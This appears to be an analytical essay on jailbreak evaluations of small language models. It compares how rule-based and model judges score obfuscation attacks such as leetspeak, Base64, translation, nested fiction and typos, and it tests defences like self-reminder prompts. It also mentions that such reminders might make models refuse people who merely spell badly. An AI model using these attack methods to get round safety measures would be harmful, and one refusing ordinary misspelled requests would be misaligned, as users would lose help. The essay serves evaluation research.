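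The judge was Phi-4 14B, also one of the models under test. Nobody has yet checked its ratings against human labels, so the number of partial answers that contained any real help is unknown. The judge received only the first 500 characters of each response, roughly 80 words. It might therefore have rated an answer as partly compliant if the answer began by decoding the request and then refused, and it might have underrated the harm in answers that reached the harmful details later.

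The study's older, rule-based judge counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of 20 phrases or was shorter than 50 tokens, and as a success otherwise. It looked for straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals such as "I can’t" when a model used a curly one, as Llama 3.2 3B did. It also counted many confused attempts at decoding as successes. Niloy and Rahaman now report these results only for comparison. The choice of judge changed which model looked worst, from Llama 3.1 8B under the rules to Mistral under the content judge.

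### Scoring misunderstandings as successes

Maddula's labels let us estimate how much difference such rules make. The middle columns below count both harmful answers and comprehension failures as successes. The last column comes from an October version of Niloy and Rahaman's study, which used the rules and ten obfuscated prompts per model.

| Model | Leetspeak, harmful | Leetspeak, harmful or misunderstood | Base64, harmful or misunderstood | Mixed obfuscation, rule-based success |
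| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 8.3% | 92.7% | 96.7% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 37.3% | 27.0% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 42.0% | 91.7% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 17.0% | 30% |
| Average | 2.8% | 44.3% | 58.1% | 52.5% |

Scoring Maddula's responses this way would have made leetspeak and Base64 look like strong attacks, with averages on either side of Niloy and Rahaman's. The match for individual models is loose, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. The two scoring rules also differ slightly, since a reply like "I cannot decode this" reflects a misunderstanding of the request but would match a refusal phrase. Still, the difference in scoring explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two tests.

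The stricter threshold also narrows the gap between the studies. Niloy and Rahaman's rate for fully harmful answers is 7.1%, which is much closer than 62.3% to Maddula's 2.40% for leetspeak. Easier disguises in the mixture, such as separated letters, could account for some of the remaining gap.

| | Maddula | Niloy and Rahaman, November version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 300 requests, each in plain text and six disguises | 50 prompts in each of five attack families |
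| Disguises | Scored separately | Scored as one family |
| Main judge | Nemotron 3 Ultra, not under test | Phi-4 14B, also under test |
| Text judged | Whole response, with a 75-word limit on three models | First 500 characters |
| Threshold for success | Help that someone could act on | Partial or fully harmful response |
| Human check of the judge | One annotator, 150 responses | None yet |

Maddula's design is better suited to measuring what a disguise does, because each request is its own control. The results support the claim that a fixed, heavy form of leetspeak rarely gets harmful help from these models, often because they can't read it. Lighter leetspeak could work better, but Maddula didn't test any.

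Niloy and Rahaman's results support only the claim that small models often respond to obfuscated prompts with something the study's judge doesn't label a clean refusal. This is weaker than their ranking suggests. The attack families used different prompts, so even with a perfect judge, the results couldn't show whether obfuscation or the underlying requests caused the difference.

### Other judges, similar mistakes

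Simple judges of jailbreak success are especially error-prone with small models. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) found that small models sometimes gave unrelated answers, which noticeably inflated the measured success rate under rule-based matching, and switched to Llama Guard 3, a trained guard classifier. In the translation attacks that Nguyen and colleagues examined, 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses simply translated the request back into English, which keyword matching can count as a success.

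Language models used as judges make similar mistakes. Hughes and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes labelled a response harmful when it only restated the disguised request or tried to decipher it. They therefore excluded responses of 50 words or fewer, near copies of the request, and responses with phrases that showed the model was trying to decode a message. Zhang and colleagues tested a yes-or-no jailbreak judge on answers to harmless plain prompts, and it wrongly reported a jailbreak 61% to 70% of the time.

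Which judge is stricter also depends on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues compared a trained classifier with a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. On translated requests, the success rate was 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the language model. On an attack that nests the request inside layers of science fiction, it was 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model. Subtracting a fixed amount from every published rate therefore wouldn't correct them.

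*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on responses to several attacks, including repeated random typos. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. The typo attack had the highest success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The near-chance accuracy applies to the borderline answers that determine whether an attack appears to work, but it wouldn't apply to ordinary refusals, which are much easier to recognise.

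### Self-reminders and other defences

Niloy and Rahaman also tried four defences on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used only 20 prompts per model, ten obfuscated and ten role-play, and scored the answers with the flawed rules. The table gives the number of apparent successes out of 20.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 9 |
| Keyword blacklist | 7 | 5 |
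| Self-reminder | 2 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 1 |
| "Perplexity" filter | 10 | 9 |

A self-reminder is a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests whatever their framing, persona or encoding. The drop from 19 successes to 3 across the two models is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from harmless, confused answers becoming refusals. If a model rambled about an unreadable string without the reminder and declined to answer with it, the change would count as a prevented jailbreak under the rules, even though the rambling answer gave no harmful help. The October version reported no false positives for the reminder, but the current one lists that rate as unmeasured. A reminder that makes a model more likely to refuse odd text could also make it refuse people who merely spell badly.

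Paraphrasing seemed to make Mistral worse, but the difference was only two prompts. Each model had to paraphrase its own input, which is a poor setup for Mistral if it can't read the disguised text. A separate, more capable paraphraser might have done better.

The so-called perplexity filter scored features such as special characters, encoding patterns and mixed scripts. Jain and colleagues had used a language model to measure how predictable the text was, but this filter did not, so its failure here is little evidence about how well real perplexity filters work.

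### From small models to large ones

Niloy and Rahaman found that larger models tended to be less vulnerable, but the trend wasn't statistically significant (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12), so they conclude that size doesn't significantly predict robustness. But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a real trend. The models also came from five developers with different safety training.

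Neither study tested a frontier model, and the reasons for a harmless answer may change as models grow. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined why models gave harmless answers, though it varied the language of the text rather than its spelling. In a sample of 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 40.0% were genuine refusals, and 51.5% were failures to produce a usable answer or objections to the language. In a related check on models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and on closed commercial models, genuine refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9% in every language.
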